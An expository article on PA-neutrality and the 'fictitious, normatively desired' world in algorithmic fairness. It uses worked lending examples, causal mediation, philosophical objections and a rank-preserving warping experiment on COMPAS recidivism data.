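# PA-neutrality in algorithmic decisions: leaving protected attributes and their effects out of prediction

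## What it means to ignore an attribute and its effects

PA-neutrality requires a decision about a person to ignore a protected attribute (PA), such as ethnicity or sex, and the effects that attribute has had on the person's life, for example through schooling, residence or socialisation. The term comes from *What is Fairness?* (2025) by Bothmann, Peters and Bischl. The requirement matters most when a decision rests on a statistical prediction, such as a bank's estimate of whether an applicant will repay a loan.

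A protected attribute is a characteristic that law or social norms forbid as a basis for certain decisions. Protected attributes differ from place to place. For insurance, *A scalable toolbox for exposing indirect discrimination in insurance rates* (Côté, Côté and Charpentier, 2025) gives the examples of gender in Europe, race in Texas, religion in California and credit score in Ontario. As credit score shows, a protected attribute does not need a biological basis.

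The outcome that a model predicts is its target, and choosing one takes some judgment. A parole board wants to know who will reoffend, but no record holds every offence, so the board imagined in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) predicts reconviction within five years instead. Its model finds patterns in past cases that connect the target with features, which are facts on file when the board decides, such as age or education. The model then uses a new prisoner's features to predict the target. The decision is a separate step. Two lenders who both predict a 20% risk of default for the same applicant may decide differently, because each can refuse the loan, charge more interest or lend on the usual terms.

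### Causal graphs, mediators and confounders

Take an invented lender whose applicants fall into two groups of equal size, group 1 and group 0. Group membership is the protected attribute. Some applicants live in a poorly served district: 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0. Everyone starts with a default risk of 0.10, living in the district adds 0.10, and belonging to group 1 adds 0.05:

risk = 0.10 + 0.10 × district + 0.05 × group

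"District" is 1 for residents of the poorly served district and 0 for everyone else, and "group" is 1 or 0. The average risk is 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.21 in group 1 and 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 in group 0, a gap of 0.09.

A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which an arrow means that one directly influences another. In this lender's graph, arrows run from group to district, from district to default, and directly from group to default. The district is a mediator, a variable through which the attribute affects the target. The effect through the district is called the mediated effect. The share of group 1 living in the district is 40 percentage points higher, and living there adds 0.10 to the risk of default, so the mediated effect is 0.04. The remaining 0.05 is the direct effect, which does not pass through the district.

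A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither influences the other. In a small graph, Côté and colleagues show income affecting both a driver's credit history and the cost of the driver's claims. Credit history therefore correlates with claims, but repairing a driver's credit record would not prevent accidents. For the lender, age could be a confounder. If young applicants more often live in the poorly served district, and also default more often wherever they live, then comparing residents with non-residents overstates the district's effect on default. Comparing applicants of the same age corrects this.

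Holding a mediator fixed has a different result. Comparing the two groups among applicants from the same district gives 0.05 instead of 0.09, because it excludes the effect that passes through the district. So the lender has to know which variables cause which before deciding what to hold fixed, and often cannot learn that from the data alone.

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, use a fuller graph for credit, with a binary protected attribute, the risk of non-repayment, the amount of credit, existing debt, and age as a confounder. They assume that nothing in the graph causes the protected attribute. If that holds, and no common cause is missing from the graph, any difference between the groups' average risks is an effect of the attribute, direct or mediated. The invented example makes the same assumption, so its whole gap of 0.09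 counts as an effect of the attribute.

### How firm the line between direct and mediated is

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines a direct effect as how the outcome responds when one variable changes and all the others in the analysis stay fixed. He quotes a US appeals court that used much the same test in a 1996 employment case, asking whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same".

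When effects add up, as they do for the lender, the direct effect is a single number and the mediated effect is the total minus the direct effect. When effects interact, the direct effect can be defined in more than one way. Suppose that belonging to group 1 added 0.05 outside the district but 0.10 inside it. What Pearl calls the controlled direct effect is the effect of changing only the group when everyone is placed in the same district, which is 0.05 or 0.10 depending on the district. The natural direct effect is the effect of changing only the group when people stay where they would live as members of group 0, which is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06. The natural indirect effect, which changes where people live but not their group, is still 0.04. The total gap is now 0.12, and the remaining 0.02 arises only when both changes happen together.

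The split between direct and mediated effects also depends on which mediators the graph contains. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) treats a direct effect as relative to a chosen mediator, so the effect may still run through other variables. If the lender began to record schooling, and 0.03 of the 0.05 direct effect turned out to run through it, the direct effect would drop to 0.02 and the mediated effect would rise to 0.07, though nothing in any applicant's life had changed. Removing "the direct effect" of an attribute therefore means removing something that varies with the lender's records.

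### Deleting the attribute

The simplest way to ignore an attribute is to delete it from the inputs and change nothing else. This approach is called fairness through unawareness. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines an algorithm as fair in this sense if it does not explicitly use the attribute.

Suppose the lender does this and fits a new model with the district as its only feature. Group 1 makes up 75% of applicants in the poorly served district, because 60% of group 1 and 20% of the equally large other group live there. Elsewhere its share is one third. The best prediction is now 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.2375 for a resident and 0.10 + 0.05/3, or about 0.117, for a non-resident. The district's weight in the model has risen from 0.10 to about 0.121, although the effect of living there has not changed. The groups' average predictions are about 0.189 and 0.141,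 a gap of about 0.048.

The extra 0.021 on the district is a proxy effect, the weight that a permitted variable receives because it stands in for an omitted protected attribute. It also affects group 0. Residents of the district from that group have a true risk of 0.20, but the model now predicts 0.2375 because most of their neighbours belong to group 1. Members of group 1 who live elsewhere benefit, since their prediction falls from 0.15 to 0.117.

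People use the word "proxy" loosely here. Tschantz distinguishes a variable's capacity to reveal an attribute from a model's use of the variable for that purpose. Côté and colleagues prefer to speak of proxy effects rather than proxies, since even a genuine risk factor can have some. The district, for example, itself raises the risk of default, so 0.10 of its weight is justified and only the remainder comes from its association with the protected attribute.

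Sometimes a feature's entire weight in a model comes from its correlation with a protected attribute. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) describes a clerk who sets interest rates by salary and race and ignores zip codes. A model trained on the clerk's past decisions without the race column still gives zip code a weight, which grows in proportion to the correlation between zip code and race. The model therefore reproduces redlining, the practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood.

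Deleting a protected attribute can even create a gap between the predictions for different groups when the attribute has no effect on the target. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that predicts accidents from car colour. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that uses only car colour would overcharge them. In a linear model, including race corrects this, because the model can then discount the part of the preference for red that is associated with race and keep the part associated with aggression.

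The milder pattern of the lending example also appears in *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026), which calculates premiums from a fitted statistical model, once with race and once without. Leaving race out narrowed the gap between the groups' average prices but did not close it, and proxy effects probably account for some of the remaining gap.

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, points out that zip codes, surnames and occupations can carry the same information as the attribute, and reports that firms typically remove the features they identify as proxies. He measures how much a feature reveals by the factor by which it shifts the odds of group membership. For the invented district that factor is 3, because learning that an applicant lives there raises the odds that the applicant belongs to group 1 from 1:1 to 3:1. If the lender deletes the district too, every applicant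 gets the same prediction, 0.165, which removes the gap but leaves the lender unable to tell safer loans from riskier ones.

### Three policies, from lenient to strict

The lender has three policies between using all the information and using none. It can delete the attribute, remove the attribute's direct and proxy effects, or remove its direct, proxy and mediated effects. The table compares the resulting predictions with those of a model that uses all the information.

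| Policy | Outside the district | In the district | Average, group 1 | Average, group 0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use everything | 0.15 (group 1), 0.10 (group 0) | 0.25 (group 1), 0.20 (group 0) | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Delete the attribute | 0.117 | 0.238 | 0.189 | 0.141 | 0.048 |
| Remove direct and proxy effects | 0.125 | 0.225 | 0.185 | 0.145 | 0.04 |
| Remove mediated effects as well | 0.10 | 0.133 (group 1), 0.20 (group 0) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |

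To remove direct and proxy effects, the lender first fits a model with the attribute included, so that the district gets its proper weight of 0.10, and then averages the attribute out, giving every applicant half of the 0.05. Grabowicz and colleagues describe the general aim as removing the influence of the protected attribute while preserving that of the remaining features. The lender needs to know which group its past borrowers belong to, but not which group a new applicant belongs to. The average improvement over deletion looks slight, 0.04 against 0.048, but it can change who gets a loan. If the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 0.23, it rejects every applicant from the district when it uses the model with the attribute deleted, and nobody when it uses the corrected model.

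The mediated effect remains after that correction, because group membership leads more members of group 1 to live in the poorly served district. To remove this effect as well, the lender has to ask where each applicant would live if the attribute had no influence. If the conditions of group 0 are the standard, 20% of group 1 would live in the district instead of 60%. If, in addition, belonging to group 1 never keeps anyone out of the district, then one third of its group 1 residents would live there anyway. The lender cannot tell which third, so it assigns each of them the average, 0.10 + 0.10/3, or about 0.133. Residents from group 0 stay at 0.20, since the attribute is not why they live there.

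Both groups now have the same average prediction, 0.12, which is called demographic parity. Predictions still vary between applicants, unlike when everyone received 0.165. If the lender had recorded age, it could also use age, because group membership does not cause it. The average prediction is below the true overall default rate of 0.165, but a lender that has to cover its losses can add 0.045 to each prediction and keep the group averages equal.

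PA-neutrality in the full sense is this strictest policy, which removes direct, proxy and mediated effects together. It requires much more than deleting the attribute, both in what the lender must know and in what the predictions must achieve. The lender needs a causal graph, an estimate of each effect, a standard for what life would look like without the attribute's influence and, in this example, each new applicant's group.

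That last requirement makes it easy to confuse PA-neutrality with PA-focus, the deliberate use of a protected attribute to favour people who have it, as in affirmative action. Two neighbours with the same address get predicted risks of 0.133 and 0.20, and the neighbour in group 1 gets the lower one. But the lower figure is only an estimate of the risk this applicant would pose if the attribute had had no effect. A lender goes further and practises PA-focus if it already has neutral predictions and accepts members of group 1 up to a predicted risk of 0.20 but members of group 0 only up to 0.15.

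## The proposal to decide as if the attribute had no effects

Under the strictest of the lender's policies, a member of group 1 in the poorly served district gets a predicted default risk of 13.3%, although people like her default 25% of the time. A lender needs a good reason to act on such a figure. Bothmann and colleagues base theirs on Aristotle, who holds in Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that justice gives equal shares to equals and unequal shares to unequals, in proportion to their worth. Aristotle also saw that the rule settles little by itself, because people who accept it disagree about how to measure worth. He remarks that democrats measure it by free birth, oligarchs by wealth or noble birth, and aristocrats by excellence.

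### The argument in steps

For Bothmann and colleagues, the measure of worth depends on the task. Their early drafts call it "worthiness", w, and later ones "task-specific merit", m. Treatment follows from it by a rule s, so that t = s(w) or, in the later notation, t = s(m). For a lender, merit could be the probability of repaying, and s could turn that probability into an interest rate. Laid out as premises, the argument runs like this:

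1. A treatment is fair if it treats equals equally and unequals unequally.
2. People are equal if they have equal merit for the task at hand, so treatment should depend on merit: t = s(m).
3. Society forbids certain decisions to rest on protected attributes. Two people who differ only in such an attribute therefore count as equal.
4. The attribute also changes other facts about people, such as their education and income. Two people who differ only through these consequences count as equal too.
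5. Society may take responsibility for the consequences, even if the person or firm making the decision did nothing to cause them.
6. A fair decision therefore uses the merit each person would have if the attribute had no causal effect on the target, whether directly or through other variables.

The world in the conclusion is called the "fictitious, normatively desired" (FiND) world. Leininger and colleagues keep each person's protected attribute, such as ethnicity or sex, unchanged in this world and remove only the effects that reach the target. If ethnicity influences which music people like, and music has nothing to do with repaying loans, the lender can leave that influence alone.

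### Real and fictitious probabilities

The proposal replaces π, the real probability that the target occurs for a person, with ψ, the probability that it would occur in the FiND world. Both are defined for an individual with all of her characteristics, recorded or not. For a group 1 resident of the district, the real probability of default, π, is 0.25, while ψ is 0.20 if she would have lived there anyway and 0.10 if her group membership brought her there. The lender's figure of 0.133 is an average over these two cases.

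A lender can check an estimate of π by waiting to see who defaults, but it cannot check an estimate of ψ this way because the FiND world is hypothetical. It can only approximate that world by adjusting real data, a step known as warping, and repayment records will not reveal mistakes in the adjustment.

Bothmann and colleagues use the two probabilities to define two kinds of unfairness. A treatment is descriptively unfair if it breaks Aristotle's rule when merit is measured in the real world, and normatively unfair if it breaks the rule when merit is measured in the FiND world. The lender's model with the attribute deleted is descriptively unfair to group 0 residents of the district, because it estimates their risk at 0.2375 when their true risk is 0.20. A perfect predictor of π would remove that unfairness, but it would still be normatively unfair to the group 1 residents who live in the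 district because of their group membership. Descriptive unfairness does not require a protected attribute, since an inaccurate model can rate two equally safe borrowers differently for many reasons. Bothmann and colleagues therefore treat good predictive performance as a requirement of fairness, contrary to the common view that the two conflict.

Assuming that the attribute has no effects leaves open what conditions everyone would live under. The lender used group 0's conditions as its standard, but it could have used group 1's. It would then have asked how risky group 0 would be if 60% of its members lived in the district and all of them had the extra 0.05 risk. Half of the group 0 applicants now living elsewhere would then live in the district, so each applicant now living elsewhere gets a risk of 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20.

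| Standard | Outside, group 1 | Outside, group 0 | In the district, group 1 | In the district, group 0 | Average, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions of group 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.133 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Conditions of group 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Leininger and colleagues note that either direction eliminates the attribute's effect, and the averages in the table confirm this. Individuals can still gain or lose, however. Neighbours in the district get different predictions under one standard and the same prediction under the other, because residence is recorded only as yes or no. With a finer mediator, such as years of schooling, the lender could match people by their rank within their own group, and both standards would put applicants in the same order.

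Bothmann and colleagues leave the main normative questions to people outside machine learning: what counts as merit for a task, how treatment should vary with merit, and which attributes deserve protection. The answer to the last question can determine whether a system is approved. In *Privilege Scores*, Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues (2025) imagine an auditor who finds that a bank's model shifts predictions for people who wear glasses and for Black women. She reports the first finding for monitoring, because no law protects people who wear glasses, but refuses to approve the system because of the second.

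### How the proposal differs from counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues introduced counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's prediction would be the same if their protected attribute had been different, along with its effects. For a woman, this means comparing her prediction with the one she would have received had she been a man. In the FiND world, she is still a woman, but being one has made no difference to her chances of repaying.

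Leininger and colleagues show that predictions made in the FiND world satisfy counterfactual fairness, but the reverse does not hold. A lender that predicts 0.165 for every applicant is counterfactually fair, because changing an applicant's group would not change the prediction. It is still normatively unfair, because it treats people who would be unequal in the FiND world as equals. Counterfactual fairness restricts what may affect a prediction, while the FiND world also defines the quantity to be predicted.

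According to Leininger and colleagues, another key difference is that counterfactual fairness need not equalise predictions between groups. This difference disappears under their own assumptions. They assume that nothing causes the attribute and that no common cause is missing from the graph, so both groups have the same mix of background factors. A counterfactually fair model gives each member of group 1 the prediction that the same background factors would have produced in group 0, so the groups' average predictions are equal. A gap can remain only if something else connects the attribute with the background factors.

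### Merit and need

A cut-off is already in tension with premise 1. A lender that accepts everyone with a predicted risk below 0.20 treats applicants at 0.05 and 0.19 alike, though they are unequal. The lender could vary the interest rate instead, or one could read the second half of Aristotle's rule as permitting unequal treatment of unequals rather than requiring it. Neither change weakens the argument much.

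Premise 2 causes more trouble, because for some tasks merit means need. Suppose that the lender offers free advice to borrowers who are likely to miss payments, but has room for only some of them. The group 1 resident has a real risk of 0.25 and her neighbour from group 0 has a risk of 0.20, so she needs the advice more. But if the lender uses the FiND figures, which are 0.133 for her and 0.20 for her neighbour, it gives the place to the neighbour. The rule is meant to protect her from the effects of her group membership, but here it stops her from getting help with them.

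Bothmann and colleagues tie both merit and the norms about equality to the task, so they can reply that society can decide to count the consequences of an attribute when it hands out help but not when it hands out loans. But then they would have to argue the case separately for each task, and the argument does not support a general duty to replace π with ψ.

### From the attribute to its consequences

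The argument depends mainly on premise 4, since premise 3 alone would support a much milder policy. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) supports premise 4 by arguing that most if not all protected attributes are social constructs that people used to sort others into groups, and that this sorting shaped the material opportunities of several generations. The label alone therefore does not capture what it means to belong to the group. A lender that ignores the label but considers an applicant's address, debts and schooling still takes into account most of what belonging to the group involves.

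The objection is that a ban on using ethnicity concerns a decision-maker's reasons. If a lender turns down an applicant because of her debts, its reason is the debts, whatever led to them. The lender also passes the US appeals court's test that Pearl quotes, because changing only the applicant's race would not change the decision. The law may go further than this test. So premise 4 does not follow from premise 3. It is a further norm, which someone who accepts the ban on using ethnicity can consistently reject.

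For some tasks, hardly anyone would accept the proposal at all. If medical schools gave women worse surgical training, some women would operate less well than they otherwise would have. A hospital that hired applicants based on the skill they would have had in the FiND world would pass the harm from the schools' discrimination on to its patients. Lending raises the same problem to a lesser degree, because a lender can spread a loss over many customers, while a patient bears the harm of a bad operation alone.

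The phrase "no effects" also has two readings, which *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) separates with the example of Oona, a child who is not allowed to watch *Game of Thrones*. One can ask whether Oona could watch it if she were not a child, or whether she could watch it if childhood did not involve parents supervising what children watch. The FiND world is closer to the second question, because it keeps people in their groups and changes what membership brings with it. But if being treated in certain ways is part of what makes someone a member of an ethnic group, removing that treatment changes the group as well as its effects. Bothmann and colleagues can accept some of this, since they need to remove only the effects on one target, but it makes their standard harder to picture than the word "effect" suggests.

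### How much belongs to ethnicity

Education has many causes, and premise 4 requires someone to decide which part of it is a consequence of ethnicity. In the lender's example, 0.03 of the extra risk in group 1 might come through schooling. Suppose this figure drops to 0.01 among applicants whose parents had the same income. If low parental income is itself a consequence of the family's ethnicity, the lender should remove the whole 0.03. If it is a separate cause of poor schooling that is more common in group 1, the lender should remove only 0.01 and leave the other 0.02 in its predictions. The lender can't tell from the applicants' records which description is better, though a historian could offer useful evidence.

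Under Leininger and colleagues' assumptions, every average difference between the groups, including in parental income, is an effect of the attribute. This simplifies estimation, but an applicant's ethnicity and her parents' income both stem from her parents and grandparents, a common cause that the assumptions exclude.

A wrong graph can produce measurable errors. *Privilege Scores* tests this in simulations of 1,000 mortgage applicants, repeated 50 times, in which the protected attribute influences a variable that the assumed graph treats as independent of it. The simulations estimate the privilege score, which is a person's real prediction minus their prediction in the fair world and runs from −1 to 1. With the wrong graph, the average error of one estimation method rose from almost zero to 0.037. A second method stayed nearly unbiased, but its mean squared error rose from 0.012 to 0.017.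 The paper recommends drawing up the graph with experts in the field, which is sensible for factual mistakes. But while a simulation has a known true graph, experts may agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether parental income "belongs" to ethnicity.

The question of shares does not arise under the "We're All Equal" worldview. *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes a construct space, which holds the truth about people, from the observed space of records. "We're All Equal" is the assumption that groups are essentially the same in the construct space, so differences in the records come from distorted observation. The opposite worldview, "What You See Is What You Get", is the assumption that the records are accurate. Leininger and colleagues point out that "We're All Equal" and the FiND world both imply a target that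 is statistically independent of the protected attribute.

They reach that conclusion for different reasons, though. Someone who holds that all groups are equal has to say that the 21% default rate of group 1 misrepresents its members. Bothmann and colleagues can accept that 21% of them really did default, and argue that the lender should not hold the extra 9 percentage points against them. Their position requires a weaker factual claim and is easier to defend when the target is as well recorded as a missed payment.

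Even so, Leininger and colleagues justify equal rates by presuming that historical discrimination and biased data collection account for the whole difference between groups. The definition of the FiND world also removes effects that have other causes. Recent immigrants, for instance, often have short credit histories because they have had little time to build them. If the lender's graph has an arrow from ethnicity to the length of a credit history, the FiND world removes this effect too, though neither discrimination nor faulty records caused it. Either the justification has to cover effects that did not arise from injustice, or the definition has to leave them in place.

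### Preserving bias and transforming it

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, sort fairness methods by how they treat the present state of society. Bias-preserving methods take it as a neutral starting point and require a model's errors to be spread evenly, for example through equal error rates in each group. A model that predicted every default correctly would meet this requirement, because it would make no errors in either group, and it would reproduce the gap between 21% and 12% exactly. Bias-transforming methods assume that the present state is itself the product of injustice and try to correct for "historical inequalities which actively ought to be eroded", a phrase that Bothmann and colleagues quote in *Privilege Scores*.

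The proposal to use ψ is bias-transforming, and it is more specific than most such methods because it defines what to correct (the attribute's effects on the target) and when to stop. But classifying it this way does not help to justify it. Whether the present state is neutral is a question about history and justice, and a gap between groups in the data is compatible with either answer.

Leininger and colleagues remark that bias-transforming actions can count as a type of affirmative action, which blurs the line between PA-neutrality and PA-focus. PA-neutrality still gives a lender no ground for going further once it has moved everyone to their FiND prediction and the attribute's effects are gone, whereas PA-focus has no such built-in limit. In practice, this distinction depends on how accurately the lender estimates ψ, because a lender that overestimates the attribute's effect will unintentionally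 favour group 1.

### Who pays for the past

Even if society takes responsibility for the effects of past injustice, premise 5 contains no reason for it to do so by changing a lender's predictions. The cost then falls on the lender's owners or customers instead of on society as a whole. Members of group 1 default on about 21 of every 100 loans, but a lender that sets its interest by the FiND average of 0.12 has planned for only 12, so its owners pay for the other nine. If the lender adds 0.045 to everyone's prediction to break even, its customers in group 0, some of whom are poor residents of the same district, pay for 16.5 defaults per 100 loans when they cause only 12.

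The state could pay instead by guaranteeing the loans, so that the lender uses ψ and the treasury covers the nine extra defaults. It could also improve the district, which would help residents from both groups and lower the real risk. Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) lends support to this approach. It holds that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. Rawls looks mainly to institutions such as schools to bring this about, and these affect people's prospects long before a bank estimates their risk of default. Anderson's *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) argues that egalitarians should aim to end oppressive relations between people, and on her view, too, a corrected score is at best a small part of the remedy.

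The method can also suggest where help might work better. In data on 22,407 law students, Bothmann and colleagues' *Privilege Scores* found that Black students' predicted chance of passing the bar exam was on average 0.149 lower than in the fair world. Of this, 0.111 ran through the LSAT, the law school admission test, and 0.022 through undergraduate grades. The paper concludes that policies for racial equality should aim to equalise LSAT scores. That conclusion is hasty, because coaching could raise test scores without making anyone more likely to pass the bar, but the finding is a reason to look at what happens before law school.

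However, upstream help comes too late for people who are already applying. A better school opened this year does nothing for a 40-year-old woman who wants a mortgage. Leininger and colleagues also reject the idea that a bank is a bystander. They consider it unjust in itself to base a loan decision on historical disparities, and they want banks to actively correct for those disparities. This reply is convincing where lenders helped to create the disparity, as with redlining, but applying it to a new lender with no such past assumes what premise 5 was supposed to show. The argument needs an additional premise, that the decision at hand is a proper place to meet society's responsibility. That premise will be easier to defend for a large bank with a public guarantee than for a credit union whose members are poor.

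### A person's own choices

Some effects of a protected attribute pass through people's own decisions. *Privilege Scores*, by Bothmann and colleagues, gives the invented example of Amina, a mortgage applicant whose predicted probability of repaying is 0.30. It would be 0.97 in a world where gender had no effects, so her privilege score is −0.67. The paper splits this score by path. Not having a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) contributes −0.25, and not having a leadership job contributes −0.12. The remaining −0.30 comes from neither path and may reflect direct discrimination or unrecorded mediators.

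They suggest the bank could argue in its defence that a career path is a valid reason for a higher credit risk. If that defence succeeds, 0.37 of the difference stays and Amina's prediction rises only to about 0.60. The other 0.30 would still support her complaint.

Philosophers have debated such cases under the name of luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are unjust when they come from bad luck and acceptable when they come from choice. Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, distinguishes option luck, the outcome of gambles a person deliberately took, from brute luck, which she could not have avoided by choosing differently. He also holds people responsible for ambitions and tastes they identify with. On that view, if Amina is glad that she studied literature, she is responsible for the lower income that came with it. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*,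 disagrees about tastes. He thinks it matters whether a person could have avoided forming them. On his view, if everyone around Amina had treated engineering as a subject for boys, her preference for literature was partly bad luck.

The FiND world matches neither position fully. In this fair world, Amina's value for a STEM degree rises from 0 to 0.6, because someone like her would have had an estimated 60% chance of choosing one if gender had had no influence. The other 40% still counts as her own choice. A woman who did take a STEM degree keeps it. The method removes the difference between men's and women's choices and leaves differences among women mostly unchanged.

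Roemer (1998) defends nearly the same procedure in *Equality of Opportunity*. He sorts people into types by circumstances beyond their control and measures effort by a person's rank within her type. On this measure, a student at the 80th percentile of a disadvantaged type has tried as hard as one at the 80th percentile of a privileged type, even if she spent fewer years at school, because the typical effort in a type is itself a circumstance. Methods that approximate the FiND world by preserving ranks use the same idea. They also share the weakness of Roemer's measure, which counts the whole difference between two groups as circumstance even if the groups want different things for reasons their members would endorse on reflection.

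Luck egalitarians would go further than Bothmann and colleagues and also correct for unchosen disadvantages that protected attributes did not cause. A group 0 resident of the poorly served district may have grown up there and had no more choice about it than his neighbour. His prediction stays at 0.20, because the cause of his bad luck is not on the list of protected attributes. If premise 5 is justified because people should not suffer for what they did not choose, it is hard to see why the remedy should depend on that list.

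### Letting some paths stand

Several of these objections, including those about the surgeon's skill and Amina's degree, are arguments for exceptions. A 2024 preprint by Bothmann and colleagues defined the FiND world without exceptions. By 2025, according to Leininger and colleagues, the paper also included an adjusted definition for cases in which norms allow the attribute to influence the target along certain paths. This brings the proposal close to path-specific fairness, which forbids the attribute's influence only along paths judged unfair. If norms permit the path through the district, the lender may keep the mediated effect, and the gap of 0.04 between the groups' average predictions returns.

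This change makes the argument easier to accept but less definite. Premise 4 now holds only for the consequences that norms do not excuse, so the dispute between Amina and her bank is now about which paths norms excuse. Leininger and colleagues use the strict version for ease of presentation, and say the extension is straightforward as long as suitable methods for adjusting the data exist.

*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) removes all of an attribute's effects by default and permits exceptions for "business necessity", but notes that data do not always suffice to calculate effects along selected paths. Under the paper's other assumptions, they do suffice if the set of excused variables is backward closed, meaning that it also includes the variables that influence its members. Amina's bank would fail this condition if her choice of degree influenced her type of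 job and the bank excused the job but not the degree. It would then need a stronger assumption, for instance that people keep their rank on a variable when the variables that influence it change.

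## Predicting reoffending on the COMPAS data

Bothmann and colleagues tested the strict version of their proposal, which excuses no paths, on court records from Florida. The records became public through a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that some American courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, and checked how many faced new charges over the next two years. The file for this follow-up has 7,214 defendants and 53 columns, according to the teaching case study *Predicting Crime*.

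Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, summarise the dispute over COMPAS. Critics complained that its error rates differed across racial groups. The company behind the score answered that it was calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in every group. Both sides accepted the recorded differences between groups as a fair starting point, but Bothmann and colleagues do not. They train their own model on the records, rather than assess the COMPAS score, and ask how the model's predictions would change if ethnicity had no effects.

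*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a flaw in the file. ProPublica dropped people who had not reoffended if it could not follow them for two years, but it did not apply the same cut-off to people who had reoffended. The file therefore contains too many reoffenders, and a model trained on it will overstate the overall risk of reoffending.

Bothmann and colleagues assume a causal graph in which the protected attribute is ethnicity (White or Non-White) and the target is reoffending within two years. Ethnicity affects the target directly and through two mediators, the number of prior offences ("priors") and the degree of the current charge (felony or misdemeanour). Age and gender are confounders. The graph has no arrow from ethnicity to either of them, so the method leaves them unchanged.

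### Rank-preserving warping

To approximate the FiND world, someone has to decide how many priors each Non-White defendant would have had if ethnicity had made no difference. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker (2023), in *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*, propose that each person should keep their rank. A man with a longer record than 80% of comparable Non-White defendants gets the record that exceeds 80% of comparable White ones. For priors, the procedure has five steps:

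1. Fit one model to Non-White defendants and another to White defendants, each predicting the number of priors from age and gender.
2. Subtract the prediction of their own group's model from each person's actual number of priors. The difference is the person's residual.
3. Work out each Non-White defendant's rank, which is the share of Non-White residuals that are no larger than theirs.
4. Find the residual at the same rank among White defendants.
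5. Add that residual to the number of priors that the White model predicts for someone of the same age and gender. The sum is the defendant's new number of priors.

White defendants are the reference group here, and their records stay as they are.

In an invented example of ten men, all aged 40, the five Non-White men have 2, 4, 6, 7 and 11 priors, and the five White men have 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. Because everyone has the same age and gender, each group's model predicts that group's average, which is 6 for the Non-White men and 4 for the White men. The White men's residuals are −3, −2, 0, 2 and 3.

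| Priors of Non-White man | Residual | Rank | White residual at that rank | New number of priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4 | 0.2 | −3 | 1 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.4 | −2 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 4 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 6 |
| 11 | 5 | 1.0 | 3 | 7 |

The Non-White men end up with the same five numbers as the White men and keep their original order. The number for the man with 11 priors falls the most, because the longest White record is much shorter than his. In real data ages differ, so the models also have to account for age. Three priors may be a lot for a 20-year-old but few for a 50-year-old, and the residual reflects this.

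Bothmann and colleagues warp the charge the same way, except that the models predict the probability of a felony. The residual is the actual charge (1 for a felony, 0 otherwise) minus that probability, so the new value is usually a fraction and can fall below 0 or above 1. They use the unrounded value in later steps and round it only where a model requires a binary value. They warp reoffending last, putting the new priors and the new charge into the White group's model. Then they train the final prediction model on the warped data, without ethnicity as a feature.

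A new defendant has no outcome yet, so the court would warp only his priors and charge, using the stored models and residuals, and enter the results in the final model. If a sixth Non-White man aged 40 arrived with 8 priors, his residual would be 2. Four of the five stored residuals are no larger, so his rank is 0.8. The matching White residual is also 2, which gives him a warped count of 6 priors. A White man with 8 priors keeps all 8. The court therefore has to know each defendant's ethnicity, as the lender with the strictest policy did.

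Bothmann and colleagues estimate only the average number of priors at each age and pool the residuals. This is an approximation, because the exact method would need the whole distribution of priors at every age, which takes more data than most applications have. It works well if the number of priors varies around the average in much the same way at every age. It probably doesn't, since a 19-year-old has had little time to build up a long record.

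### What happened to the predictions

In the COMPAS experiment of Bothmann and colleagues, warping lowered the predicted risk of Non-White defendants by 9.2 percentage points on average. The prediction fell for 76% of them and rose for the other 24%. For one 63-year-old man, warping reduced the number of priors from 23 to 15 and the predicted risk from 0.83 to 0.30.

That fall comes partly from the eight fewer priors and partly from the new model, in which the weight on priors dropped from 0.15 to 0.05. If these are weights in a logistic regression, as their size suggests, each prior multiplied the odds of reoffending by about 1.16 in the old model and multiplies them by about 1.05 in the new one. With the old weight, going from 23 priors to 15 would have lowered the man's risk only to about 0.60.

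The same arithmetic suggests why some predictions rose. The prediction for a man like him but with no priors would rise from roughly 0.13 to 0.17, because the new model gives less weight to priors and has a higher baseline for men his age. White defendants with many priors also get lower predictions, even though their records are unchanged.

The drop in the weight is large enough to need an explanation. In the warped world, Non-White defendants follow the White pattern throughout, including in how a person's record relates to reoffending, so a model trained on that world should give priors about the same weight as a model fitted to White defendants alone. Either a long record predicts reoffending much less well among White defendants than in the whole file, or the adjustment of yes-or-no outcomes has weakened the relation. Fitting the White-only model would show which, and it requires no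 knowledge of the FiND world. Until someone does this, the figure of 0.30 is hard to interpret. Bothmann and colleagues present the experiment only as an illustration of their method.

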